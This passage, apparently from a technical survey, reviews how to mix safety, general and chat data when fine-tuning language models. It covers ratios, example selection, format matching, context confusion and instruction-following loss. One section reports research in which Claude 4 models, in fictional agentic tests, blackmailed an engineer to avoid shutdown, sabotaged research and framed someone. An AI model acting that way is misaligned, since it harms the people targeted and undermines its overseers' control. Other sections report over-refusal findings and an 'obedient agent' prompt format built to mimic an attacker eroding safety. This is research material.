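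The rebound is consistent with the bound, which limits how large the gap can be but doesn't require it to shrink. The gap also concerns data like the original alignment data, while WildJailbreak consists of requests designed to get around refusals. More importantly, the theory applies to unedited answers from the original model, and that version of the data barely helped Llama.

The mismatch between self-generated data and a model's original alignment data is also larger than Fang and colleagues suggest. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, OLMo 2's self-generated requests scored 0.455 against its original alignment data, and its requests and responses together scored 0.646. These scores are higher than the public datasets' averages of 0.293 and 0.244, but still well below 1.

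Fang and colleagues suggest that too much extra data adds noise that makes the model worse at distinguishing what to refuse. Another possible cause is a shortage of difficult cases. With 7,168 examples in total, an equal balance of easy and difficult cases requires about 358 difficult ones at r = 0.1 and 1,075 at r = 0.3. The models wrote 19,456 requests each, but filtering removed many, and typically fewer than a tenth of the answers were unsafe. If the difficult cases ran out, all the remaining additions would be easy.

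A shortage would explain why the benefit leveled off, but it would explain an actual rise only if the easy cases also did some harm, for instance by including helpful answers to borderline requests. A sweep that kept the same balance at every ratio could test this. The problem may not be limited to self-generated data, since *DataRx* (2026) also found that larger shares of Aegis sometimes raised the harmful-response rate.

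### Adding general data to safety data

In several other sweeps, the safety examples are instead what the model is meant to learn, and the experimenter mixes in general data to keep it useful. A higher share of mixed-in data then means a lower share of safety examples, so the percentages in these studies aren't comparable with r in GR-SAP.

In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) taught a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. Before this training, it responded safely to only about 1% to 3% of them. They used the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers to harmless requests in every mixture, and varied the share of general data from 10% to 60%. The table gives their reported results and the approximate number of general examples at each share.

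| Share of general data | General examples | Harmful requests refused, of 16 | Harmless requests refused, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 202 | 16 | 11 |
| 30% | 780 | 16 | 5 |
| 40% | 1,213 | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 1,819 | 14 | 2 |
| 60% | 2,729 | 15 | 4 |

The fall in over-refusal from 11 requests to 2 is probably real. The apparent rise at 60% is only two requests, and each row comes from a single training run. Menezes and colleagues recommend 40% but acknowledge that their test is too small to show the shape of the curve. They added general data to a fixed safety set, so runs with a higher share of general data also trained for longer.

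Their earlier attempts show how easily a ratio can change by accident. They expanded the refusals to 1,539 examples but left the general data at 200, which cut the general data's share from about 49% to 10.6%. Over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50%. Raising the general data to 1,700 examples reduced over-refusal to 23.5%.

They then kept those 1,700 examples and increased the helpful answers from 145 to 280, with extra copies of examples about supporting someone in a crisis. Over-refusal halved again, to 11.8%, although the share of general data had hardly changed. The added examples covered requests that the model had been refusing by mistake. On larger tests, this model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

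In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models that were already aligned. They mixed 4,000 safe responses to disguised harmful requests with 4,000 to 20,000 examples from OpenOrca, a large collection of instructions and answers, so general data made up 50% to 83% of the mixture. With full fine-tuning, more general data preserved more of the models' general ability but reduced the safety gain.

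The table compares training on the safety data alone with training on a mixture that is 75% general data (12,000 OpenOrca examples). MMLU tests general knowledge and MATH-500 tests mathematics.

| Training | Llama 3.1: harmful responses on WildJailbreak | Llama 3.1: MMLU | Llama 3.1: MATH-500 | Qwen2.5: harmful responses on WildJailbreak | Qwen2.5: MMLU | Qwen2.5: MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
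| None | 18.30% | 54.5% | 45.8% | 40.05% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| Full, safety data only | 0.05% | 9.3% | 32.6% | 0.05% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| Full, with general data | 15.30% | 63.4% | 42.0% | 16.25% | 68.8% | 61.4% |
| LoRA, safety data only | 0.45% | 53.5% | 45.6% | 7.80% | 69.5% | 70.2% |

Llama's MMLU score of 9.3% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so forgetting alone can't explain it. The test counts a response as correct only if it begins with the right letter, so a refusal counts as wrong, and Mou and colleagues found that models trained this way often refused harmless instructions. Much of the apparent safety at 0.05% probably came from refusing nearly everything. Adding general data fixed this but also removed most of the gain on WildJailbreak.

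Qwen lost about 11 points on MATH-500 after full fine-tuning on safety data, and the 12,000 general examples recovered only one point. Fine-tuning with LoRA avoided nearly all of the loss without any general data, so the amount of general data a developer needs depends partly on the training method.

Mou and colleagues also compared OpenOrca with two other sources of general data. Mixing in LIMA gave the largest gain in safety and the largest loss of general ability. But LIMA has only about 1,000 examples, and they used 10,000 from each of the other two datasets, so general data made up about 20% of the LIMA mixture and 71% of the other two mixtures. This difference in ratio alone could explain the result.

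In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) give the firmest advice against mixing. They used DPO, so their results may not carry over to SFT. Each example in their safety dataset, Egida, paired a safe response to a disguised harmful request with an unsafe response that the model itself had written. They replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of this data with pairs from a general preference dataset.

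Every mixture that contained general data left the models easier to attack than safety data alone did, whether the total size or the number of safety pairs was kept the same. General pairs therefore seem to have weakened the safety training as well as replacing safety pairs. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues conclude that builders of safety datasets should leave general data out.

That experiment measured only successful attacks. Elsewhere in the same study, training on safety data alone made some models refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. After nearly 4,000 pairs, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model refused more than 20% of them. The 8-billion-parameter model's refusal rate stayed fairly stable with that many pairs, but with 50,000 it refused up to 35%, and up to 70% of a harder set. The largest Qwen model showed no such increase.

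### What the sweeps have in common

Across these results, adding general data to a fixed safety set tends to make a model answer more harmful requests and refuse fewer harmless ones. The recommendations differ mainly because Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues chose the mixture using only attack results, Menezes and colleagues also counted over-refusal, and Mou and colleagues looked at mathematics, knowledge and chat quality.

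The benefit of general data also depends on how much capability the fine-tuning removes. Garcia-Gasulla's models kept their scores on multiple-choice tests after training on safety data alone, so there was little for general data to restore on that measure. In Mou's experiment, full fine-tuning on safety data made Llama nearly useless on MMLU, and adding general data restored its performance.

Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones seem to be more useful in the mixture than ordinary general data. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on disguised harmful requests, then repeated the training with an equal number of similarly disguised harmless requests added. Refusals of disguised harmless requests fell from 74–84% to 30–51%. Harmful responses on WildJailbreak rose from 2.1% to 5.1% when the training used the hardest harmful requests,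 and from 3.1% to 7.9% when it used randomly chosen ones.

*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) also found the best balance with equal numbers, using 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 examples aimed at over-refusal. The tests covered only a narrow range, from 1,000 to 1,400 safety examples and from 600 to 1,400 over-refusal examples, so this is weak evidence for an exact ratio.

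In GR-SAP, adding more alignment data past a certain point made the model less safe, which dilution by general data can't explain. Until someone repeats that sweep with other data, r = 0.1 is best treated as the value that worked for two models and one method of making examples.

It is also unclear whether a developer should copy the share of alignment data or the number of examples. Using 4.8% safety examples worked both for Bianchi, with 1,000 of them, and for Yong and Bach, with 50, which weakly favors copying the share. But only Yong and Bach started from an aligned model, so the match may be a coincidence.

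For small task sets, it matters whether a developer copies the share of alignment examples or the number. At r = 0.1, Fang and colleagues used about 717 alignment examples with 6,451 mathematics problems. A developer with 1,000 task examples would need 111 alignment examples to match that share. Adding all 717 instead would raise r to about 0.42, well beyond the range they tested.

The option that needs less compute is to start near 111 and try about half and twice that number, using all the task data in every run and repeating each run two or three times. Training on the task data alone for as many updates as the largest mixture gets would also help separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of longer training.

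## Which safety examples work

Two equally large sets of safety examples can have opposite effects on the same model. Differences in the examples' quality, format and coverage explain much of this. Quality is how clearly the response shows the right behavior, and whether the model needed the correction. Format is how closely an example resembles the task data in layout and wording. Coverage is the range of situations in which the examples show good behavior. For example, a firm refusal to help a burglar may be high quality but in the wrong format for a model fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions, and it doesn't show how to handle a customer's personal data.

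### When safety data make a model less safe

*DataRx* found that models fine-tuned with randomly chosen safety examples were sometimes less safe than models fine-tuned with none. The researchers fine-tuned three chat models with LoRA for one epoch on each of seven ordinary tasks, including mathematics, medical questions, code and translation. For every 100 task examples, they added one safety example from BeaverTails or Aegis, for a total of about 70 to 100 per run. The table shows harmful-response rates averaged over the seven tasks and three safety tests.

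| Training data | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task data only | 20.24% | 19.06% | 78.75% |
| With random BeaverTails examples | 59.23% | 50.08% | 88.31% |
| With BeaverTails examples chosen by DataRx | 13.70% | 12.29% | 62.43% |
| With random Aegis examples | 7.50% | 13.77% | 37.77% |
| With Aegis examples chosen by DataRx | 4.31% | 4.64% | 29.96% |

Random BeaverTails examples nearly tripled Llama's rate, although they made up only 1% of the training data. Random Aegis examples cut it by more than half. For Llama and Mistral, a random sample of Aegis worked better than the best selection from BeaverTails, so the choice of dataset can matter more than how examples are selected from it.

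Safety data can do harm, as one candidate example shows. A user asks how to slip an insect into someone's food. The supposedly safe response assumes the insect is a surprise for a friend who enjoys eating bugs and starts to give advice. The original model had refused the request, so training on this example would teach it to answer.

The averages hide how little random Aegis examples helped two of the models after code training. The examples lowered Llama's rate from 30.96% to 5.37% after mathematics training, but only from 28.48% to 21.75% after code training. Mistral's rate after code training barely changed, from 81.92% to 80.71%, though Qwen's fell from 20.67% to 3.19%. The safety data also did little for any of the models after translation training. Code and translation probably have longer responses than the other tasks, so 1% of the examples may have been far less than 1% of the tokens.

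### Choosing requests that the model gets wrong

The DataRx method favors examples that correct a mistake over examples that repeat what the model already does. It first needs a measure of how strongly a response resembles a refusal. The researchers took 100 harmful requests with refusals and 100 with harmful answers, and fed each pair through the model. At every layer, they averaged the internal states for the refusals to get a center R and those for the harmful answers to get a center C. The refusal score of any request and response d at layer l is then

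s_l(d) = cos(h_l(d), R_l) − cos(h_l(d), C_l)

where h_l(d) is the model's internal state at the last token and cos is cosine similarity. The score is high when the state lies closer to the refusals than to the harmful answers.

For each candidate example, the model also writes its own response to the same request. The value of the example is

value = average over layers of [s_l(dataset response) − s_l(model's own response)]

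The method ranks the candidates by this value and keeps the highest. The value is close to zero when the dataset's response and the model's response are both refusals, as with a request to rob the Louvre (−0.02). The insect example got −0.27 because the model's response was a clearer refusal than the dataset's.

A simpler experiment supports the principle. The researchers divided harmful requests from the Aegis dataset into those a model already refused and those it answered unsafely. They paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal, so only the requests differed. All three models were safer after training on the requests they had answered unsafely than on those they had already refused.

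Comparing the dataset's response with the model's own also improved the ranking. With 100 Aegis examples, Llama's harmful-response rate was 3.36% when the ranking used only the dataset's response and 0.67% when it used the difference between the two. With BeaverTails and Mistral, the rates were 45.36% and 40.22%, so better ranking can't fully make up for a poor match between dataset and model.

A developer without access to a model's internal states could still run candidate requests through the model and keep those it answers badly. For a well-aligned model, these will probably be disguised or borderline requests, since it already refuses most openly harmful ones.

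Response length was a poor guide to quality. Choosing the Aegis examples with the longest responses left Llama with a harmful-response rate of 53.74%, seven times the rate for randomly chosen examples. The longest responses in a safety dataset may often be answers rather than refusals. The top-ranked examples usually had fairly short responses.

Even with better-selected safety examples, models that gave fewer harmful responses in tests on GSM8K generally refused more harmless requests. Larger shares of Aegis sometimes made models less safe. *DataRx* suggests that this happened because the Aegis examples covered too few kinds of harm and the models overfitted to them, but it has not tested this explanation.

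### Clear refusals from every category

In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) looked at the type of response instead. They used a classifier to sort Bianchi's 2,483 safety examples into four types: refusals of harmful requests, cooperative but safe responses to harmful requests, needless refusals of harmless requests, and ordinary answers to harmless requests. In one needless refusal, the request is to research Kentucky's robbery laws, and the response warns that robbery is illegal.

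The researchers added 50 safety examples of one type at a time to 20,000 Alpaca examples and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA. Over ten trials, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most, and helpfulness hardly changed. Their "behavior-aware" sampling therefore keeps only these refusals and draws equal numbers from each category of harm. The table shows harmful-response rates on disguised requests from SALAD-Bench, a large safety test. Without safety examples, the rate was about 58%.

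| Safety examples | Random | Balanced categories | Balanced categories, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 49.5% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 37.1% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 23.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 13.3% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 8.4% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.4% | 6.3% |

Balancing the categories helped only slightly, and at several sizes the difference was within the variation between runs. Keeping only refusals helped more, mainly with 100 or 150 examples. Even at those sizes, the whole method helped about as much as adding 30 to 55 random examples. Careful selection is therefore most useful when safety examples are expensive or when the developer wants to limit over-refusal, which rose with the number of examples.

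Pham and colleagues claim a 41% reduction in harmfulness from only 0.05% more training data. That reduction matches their result for 100 examples, which are 0.5% of the 20,000 training examples, not 0.05%. Their main model also appears to have been a base model with no trained refusals to preserve. When they repeated the test on Llama 3 Instruct, which was already aligned, selecting the examples helped less. With 100 examples, the average harm score (from 0 to 4) was 0.83 for random examples and 0.70 for selected ones.

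Selection matters more when the dataset is poor. *DataRx* also tested filtering for refusals on BeaverTails, again at about 1% of the data. Llama's harmful-response rate was 27.89%, less than half the rate with random examples but still above the 20.24% with no safety data. Adding BeaverTails examples brought the rate below 20.24% only when they were chosen with the more detailed ranking.

Replacing the bad responses may be easier. Pham and colleagues took harmful requests from BeaverTails and had GPT-4o mini write refusals for about 3,000 of them, at a cost of about 70 cents. At every sample size, these examples led to lower harmful-response rates than pairs labeled safe in BeaverTails.

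### Clinician-reviewed answers for a medical model

For many specialized products, good conduct means answering carefully rather than refusing. A patient who asks about chest pain needs an answer, and the main danger is bad advice. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked with 100,000 online conversations between patients and doctors. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the doctors' responses for risk to patients, and only 27.68% got one of the two safest scores on a five-point scale, so the task data were themselves a source of unsafe advice.

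GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 45,000 responses to make them safer while keeping the useful medical content. Clinicians reviewed 25,000 of the rewrites, which became the trusted set. The researchers built a pool of 25,000 candidates from the other 20,000 rewrites and 5,000 original responses with high risk scores. The selection method had to rank the candidates without access to the risk scores.

It used bilevel optimization, which puts one training problem inside another. The inner problem trains a model on the candidates, each with its own weight wᵢ. The outer problem adjusts the weights so that the resulting model does well on the trusted examples:

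choose w to minimize the average loss of θ*(w) on the trusted set

where θ*(w) minimizes Σᵢ wᵢ · loss(θ; candidate i)

Solving the inner problem again after every change in the weights would take far too long, so the algorithm alternates between two small steps. It updates the model on a trusted example and a candidate, then lowers the candidate's weight in proportion to its loss. A response ranks lower if the model keeps assigning it a low probability while also learning from the trusted examples. A correct but unusual answer could presumably rank lower for the same reason.

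An earlier version of this method, SEAL, tended to put most of the weight on a few examples. In one test, the top 5% of candidates received 42% of the weight, which left the ranking of the rest unreliable. After Shi and colleagues added a penalty for uneven weights, the top 5% received 13%.

They kept the top 20,000 candidates and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on them. The table shows the share of safe responses on PatientSafetyBench, a test of risks to patients.

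| Training examples | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| All 25,000 candidates | 57.30% | 79.83% |
| Random 20,000 | 62.88% | 81.76% |
| 20,000 chosen by SEAL | 64.67% | 82.62% |
| 20,000 chosen by the new method | 69.31% | 85.62% |

The new method did best, and medical ability did not fall relative to training on the full pool. But its lead of 3 to 5 points over SEAL is weak evidence, because the experiment used a single random seed and training on a random 20,000 examples beat training on all 25,000 by more than 5 points on Llama, even though both sets had about the same proportion of risky responses. The experiment also kept 80% of the pool, exactly the share of rewritten examples in it, which a developer wouldn't normally know.

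A second experiment combined the trusted and selected examples into a safety set of 45,000 and mixed it with 50,000 unscreened conversations, keeping the total amount of training the same. As the share of training examples drawn from the safety set rose from 0% to 50%, Llama's safe responses rose from 37.98% to 55.58% and its medical score rose from 19.94% to 21.28%. At 100%, safe responses reached 74.68%, but the medical score fell to 19.80%.

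The best share is so high because these safety examples also teach the task. This suggests developers should correct unsafe task responses where possible, instead of leaving them in and adding refusals to counteract them. The experiment doesn't show how much the clinicians' review contributed, because it didn't compare reviewed and unreviewed rewrites as the trusted set.

### Safety examples in the task's format

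A clear, correct refusal can still fail to protect a model if it looks nothing like the task data. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Do as I do (Safely)* by fine-tuning two older models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5, on PIQA, a set of 16,113 questions about everyday physical tasks. They presented the same questions in several formats. One added a prompt that told the model it was an "absolutely obedient agent". Another turned each question into an instruction with a fully written response.

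They then mixed in Bianchi's safety examples, either unchanged or rewritten by another language model to match a few samples of the task data. The rewriting changed the layout and style but kept the harmful request and the safe response. The table shows the harmful-response rates for GPT-3.5 at a mixing ratio of 10%.

| Format of the task data | No safety examples | Original safety examples | Rewritten safety examples |
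|---|---|---|---|
| Standard questions | 0.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Obedient agent | 55.96% | 23.85% | 0.00% |
| Instructions | 29.42% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Instructions with obedient agent | 28.27% | 12.12% | 0.00% |

On Llama, even a 1% ratio of rewritten examples usually kept the rate below 5%. With the combined format in the last row, the original examples didn't bring it below 40% at any ratio up to 50%.

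The likely reason is that a model can learn to behave differently in different prompt formats. If every obedient-agent prompt in training leads to a helpful answer and every refusal follows an ordinary chat message, the model can fit all its training data without refusing any obedient-agent prompt. Rewritten safety examples prevent this, because the model must then use the content of the request to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Lyu and colleagues' results on prompt templates fit this explanation, because their models lost the most safety on inputs formatted like the training data.

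Eiras and colleagues designed the riskier formats to imitate an attacker who wants to weaken a model's safety with harmless-looking data. With the standard format, they found almost no loss of safety and concluded that ordinary users were unlikely to make a model harmful by accident. *DataRx* disputes this, reporting substantial losses with ordinary formats, particularly at a learning rate of 0.0002, ten times its lower setting. The higher rate also improved accuracy on most tasks, so a developer could easily choose it without thinking about safety.

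In the same study, the rewriting method helped less on ordinary tasks. With Aegis, rewriting lowered the average harmful-response rate from 7.50% to 6.07% for Llama and from 13.77% to 9.59% for Qwen. With BeaverTails, it lowered Llama's rate from 59.23% to 20.46%, which was no better than using no safety data, so matching the format evidently doesn't make up for poor responses.

Rewriting safety examples in the task's format may also increase over-refusal. In Eiras and colleagues' experiments, models trained on the rewritten examples usually refused more harmless requests than models trained on the original examples, though fewer than the original Llama model, which refused 78%. A developer who puts refusals into the product's own format should therefore add harmless borderline requests in that format too. For a database assistant, both kinds of example would use the same system prompt and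 table descriptions as the real task.

### When a correct answer carries over to the wrong setting

Well-formatted safety examples with clear refusals don't help in situations the examples don't cover. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on advice that was right in its own setting and found that the models repeated it in settings where it was wrong.

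The training set for the privacy task had 1,000 questions and answers about situations where keeping or sharing data is appropriate. For example, a researcher might ask what to do with experimental data, and the right answer is to preserve it so that others can reproduce the work. The test questions were about situations where keeping or sharing data could violate people's privacy, such as when a mobile app holds sensitive information about its users.

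The researchers fine-tuned four chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A language model then scored each test answer for misalignment from 0 to 100, and answers scoring 70 or more counted as misaligned. The table shows the share of misaligned answers on the privacy questions and on the standard questions for emergent misalignment.

| Model | Privacy: before | Privacy: after | Emergent misalignment: after |
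|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.0% | 11.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.2% | 15.3% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.4% | 31.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.2% | 28.2% | 0.5% |

The standard test detected almost no problems. A filter for harmful training examples would also have flagged nothing, because all the training answers were appropriate. In another task, models were trained on examples of sex-based selection in animal breeding, and 29.2% to 51.1% of their answers to questions about human gender equality were then misaligned.

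Bakman and colleagues wrote the test questions to closely resemble the training questions, then made the test questions harder. The rates therefore show that the effect can happen but don't measure how often it happens in ordinary products. Rewording the questions reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

They also found a weaker version in Dolly, an ordinary instruction dataset. They picked out 391 examples that ask the model to choose between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tire. Training on these produced more misaligned answers about which groups of job applicants to avoid than training on 391 random Dolly examples.

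### Why thousands of generic safety examples were not enough

Privacy misalignment stayed high in all four models when Bakman and colleagues mixed in safety data. They added between 500 and 4,000 examples from a public safety dataset, using only answers labeled safe, and separately tried all 2,483 of Bianchi's examples. Misalignment didn't fall steadily as the safety data increased, even when there were four safety examples for every task example.

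They then mixed in good answers to some questions like those in the privacy test and kept the rest for testing. About 50 of these examples, or 4.8% of the mixture, brought misalignment down to the original models' rates. This is a best case because the examples closely matched the test, but no number of generic examples they tried reduced misalignment nearly as much.

The internal states of the models help explain the difference. For each training question, the researchers measured how fine-tuning had moved the state at the question's last token, and averaged this shift at each layer:

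shift_l = average of (state after fine-tuning − state before fine-tuning)

Adding the shift to the original model's states as it processed the privacy questions made it give more misaligned answers. A random shift of the same kind had much less effect.

The original model already represented the research questions and the privacy questions in similar ways. If a layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W, and training changes W by ΔW, the layer's output changes by hΔW, so similar inputs produce similar changes in output. Training the model to answer "keep the data" to research questions therefore changes how it processes privacy questions about an app in much the same way.

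To test this, the researchers subtracted part of the model's average internal state on the privacy questions from its state on the training questions during fine-tuning. This made the model represent the two kinds of question less similarly. Misalignment fell substantially in most cases. The model still learned the task, though less completely, with a final training loss of 1.32 instead of 0.94.

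The model's internal state when it refuses to give bomb-making instructions is presumably far from its state when it answers either kind of question, so training can change its advice about data while leaving the refusal intact. A set of refusals also doesn't teach the right response to the privacy questions, which is ordinary advice to delete the data or ask for consent.

These results suggest that alignment examples work better when they closely resemble the task data, whereas Hsiung and colleagues found that dissimilar data worked slightly better. They studied the data used to align the model originally, whose effect later training could overwrite. Examples in the fine-tuning mixture instead counteract the task data during the same run.

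In practice, it is hard to predict which situations the new skill will affect. A developer could write down the habit the model learns from the task data, such as "return every matching record", and look for similar requests where that habit would be wrong. Fifty examples of these may help more than thousands of refusals. Where more training isn't possible, a few good examples in the prompt also worked well, and nearly eliminated the misaligned answers in the privacy task.

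### Chat data and models that act on their own

Anthropic found a much larger gap in coverage in its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined why Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional agentic tasks, where a model uses tools to pursue a goal without a person directing each step. In one task, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds evidence of the engineer's affair, which it can use for blackmail.

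The vast majority of Claude 4's alignment data was chats without tools. The researchers concluded that this had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but not for models acting as agents. In unfamiliar situations, a model seemed to fall back on expectations from pretraining, including those from stories about badly behaved AI. It misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good conduct was partly tied to the Claude character.

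Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like the test. In each example, the model passed up an opportunity to misbehave. They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and oppose deception, and removed the instruction before training. The new responses discussed the ethical problem as well as avoiding the bad action. The table shows average misbehavior in tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

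| Added training data | Approximate size | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good actions only | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Training on roughly 10,000 examples of the correct action, in situations nearly identical to those in the test, removed less than a third of the misbehavior. Adding reasons to the responses removed most of it.

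The "difficult advice" examples resembled the test less but were much more efficient. In each, a user facing an ethical problem asks the model for help. For example, a user who protects a power grid from cyberattacks wants to let automated defenses do more without human approval. The model declines to name a threshold for acting without approval, explains why the decision belongs to the people responsible for the grid, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

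These examples were chats in which the user, not the model, had to decide what to do. Training on them still improved the model's conduct as an agent, and led to better results on a broader assessment of misaligned behavior than training on the test-like scenarios did. Examples that cover the relevant principles can therefore work without copying every situation the model might meet, at least for a model as capable as Claude Sonnet 4.

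The quality of the responses was still crucial. In the last step of making the dataset, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how the model should think and behave. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, almost as high as with no added data. Without an earlier step that improved the users' questions, the rate was only 2%.

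### Whether the reasons themselves do the work

Responses with reasons may differ from plain ones in other ways, so the Claude results don't prove that the reasons caused the improvement. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested the idea in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* with a very simple habit, putting final answers in a box. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to do this on mathematics problems and then asked it questions on other subjects.

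After training on boxed answers alone, the model boxed 10.3% of its answers to the new questions. When each training response also began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%. An irrelevant sentence, saying only that the question came from a larger set of problems, raised the rate to 62.5%, and other filler sentences gave rates as low as 21.5%. The stated rule clearly helped, but much of the improvement can come from something other than its meaning, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this.

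A reinforcement learning result also gives some support for teaching the right conduct, not just presenting the right situations. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), 5% of the training data consisted of alignment scenarios from several fields. Rewarding beneficial behavior in these scenarios improved the model's alignment broadly, but rewarding general helpfulness in the same scenarios did not reproduce the improvement.

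The Claude datasets are far larger than the few hundred safety examples that a developer might add to 1,000 task examples. Three hundred refusals of 100 tokens each total 30,000 tokens. The difficult-advice set is 100 times that size, and the largest set of test-like scenarios is more than 2,000 times that size. Kutasov and colleagues also wanted to improve a model's general conduct, not to preserve it while teaching a narrow skill. Their experiments don't show whether a few hundred difficult-advice examples would have a similar effect in a small fine-tuning mixture.

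## Keeping instruction following with general chat data

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model worse at following instructions, even if it still refuses harmful requests. For example, the model might write better database queries but answer a request for a three-paragraph letter with one sentence. The usual way to prevent this is to mix in general chat data, which can also limit over-refusal.

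### Why instruction following falls

Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, trained three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on new facts. They used 9,600 questions and answers from technical documents and, in separate runs, 9,600 from recent biomedical articles. Across the six runs, accuracy fell by an average of 35 points on four tests that require a written answer, and by 45 points on one of them, IFEval. MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, but the researchers scored it by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, so the models didn't have to write anything. In the worst case, a model's accuracy on the new questions rose by 21 points while its IFEval score fell from 71% to 9%.

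The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, compared with about 340 for the original models' answers to general instructions. After fine-tuning, the typical IFEval answer shrank from 190 words to 20. One prompt asked for a letter, all in lowercase, urging a friend to vote. The original model wrote 155 words, while the fine-tuned model wrote a single sentence that failed because it began with a capital letter. Brevity was only part of the problem, because pass rates fell by 11 points on length requirements but by 55 or more on requirements about structure or specific content.

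Long training answers can also weaken instruction following. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared chat and reasoning versions of the same base models, and the reasoning versions scored clearly lower on IFEval. On the paper's own test, which adds requirements about format, wording or length to mathematics problems, s1 met all of a prompt's requirements only 21% of the time, while five of the six other models of at least its size did so 36% of the time or more. Models also followed instructions less well as their reasoning got longer, probably because more text separated the instruction from the answer. This fits another result from Shi, Kou and Zhou, whose fine-tuned models failed least often when the length of an answer stayed within 25% of the original model's.

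Some models still follow instructions as well after narrow fine-tuning as they did before. In *iSDFT* (2026), the IFEval score was 85.1% before ordinary fine-tuning, 86.3% after training on tool use, and 85.3% after training on science. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026), Qwen3-8B scored 85.4% before and 85.6% after training on 42,000 examples that taught it to classify text for cyber harm with one-token answers. If the prompts asked for a label, these short answers followed the instruction, so they would not have taught the model to be brief elsewhere.

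### Why refusal tests miss the damage

A model that has become terse can still refuse harmful requests, because a refusal can be a single sentence. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, fine-tuned two chat models on 374 Python problems. The smaller one, Gemma 2 2B, dropped from solving 58.5% of the GSM8K mathematics problems to 19.3%. It still refused 98.8% of a set of blunt harmful requests, compared with 98.5% before fine-tuning.

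The larger model, Llama 3 8B, fell from 73.7% to 68.8% on IFEval, and Wu and colleagues again saw very little effect on refusals. A developer who tested only refusals would have released both models. Gemma's IFEval score rose from 57.6% to 60.2%, so neither refusals nor a decline in mathematics reliably predicts changes in instruction following.

### Thinking Machines' company assistant

An experiment in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) shows the effect of chat data most clearly. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents and still followed instructions, so it took Qwen3-8B, which was already post-trained, and trained it further on the documents.

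Developers often mix in some of a model's original pretraining data at this stage, but Qwen's pretraining data is not public. Thinking Machines instead used Qwen3-8B's own answers to prompts from Tulu 3, a broad public collection of chat and instruction data. The model generated these answers before it was trained on the documents. The table gives accuracy on questions about the documents and on IFEval.

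| Training | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat data | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Training on the documents alone raised the knowledge score by 25 points and lowered the IFEval score by 40. When chat data made up 30% of the mixture, the knowledge score rose by 18 points and the IFEval score fell by only 6.

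No mixture kept the original IFEval score, and neither did training on chat data alone, so the documents can't be the only cause of the loss. In every mixture, the score fell during training, then recovered slightly as the learning rate decreased. With LoRA, the model learned less about the documents and still lost some of its instruction following.

### On-policy distillation, step by step

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. In the usual form, the student learns from text that the teacher has written. On-policy distillation uses text that the student writes. Here the student was the model trained on the 70–30 mixture, and the teacher was the original Qwen3-8B. Each round of training had four steps:

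1. The student received a batch of Tulu 3 prompts and wrote its own responses. The default was 64 prompts with four responses each.
2. The teacher read each response and computed the probability it would have given to every token. It didn't write anything itself.
3. The training program computed a penalty for each token.
4. It adjusted the student's weights to make heavily penalized tokens less likely. The next round began with new responses from the updated student.

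The penalty for token xₜ is

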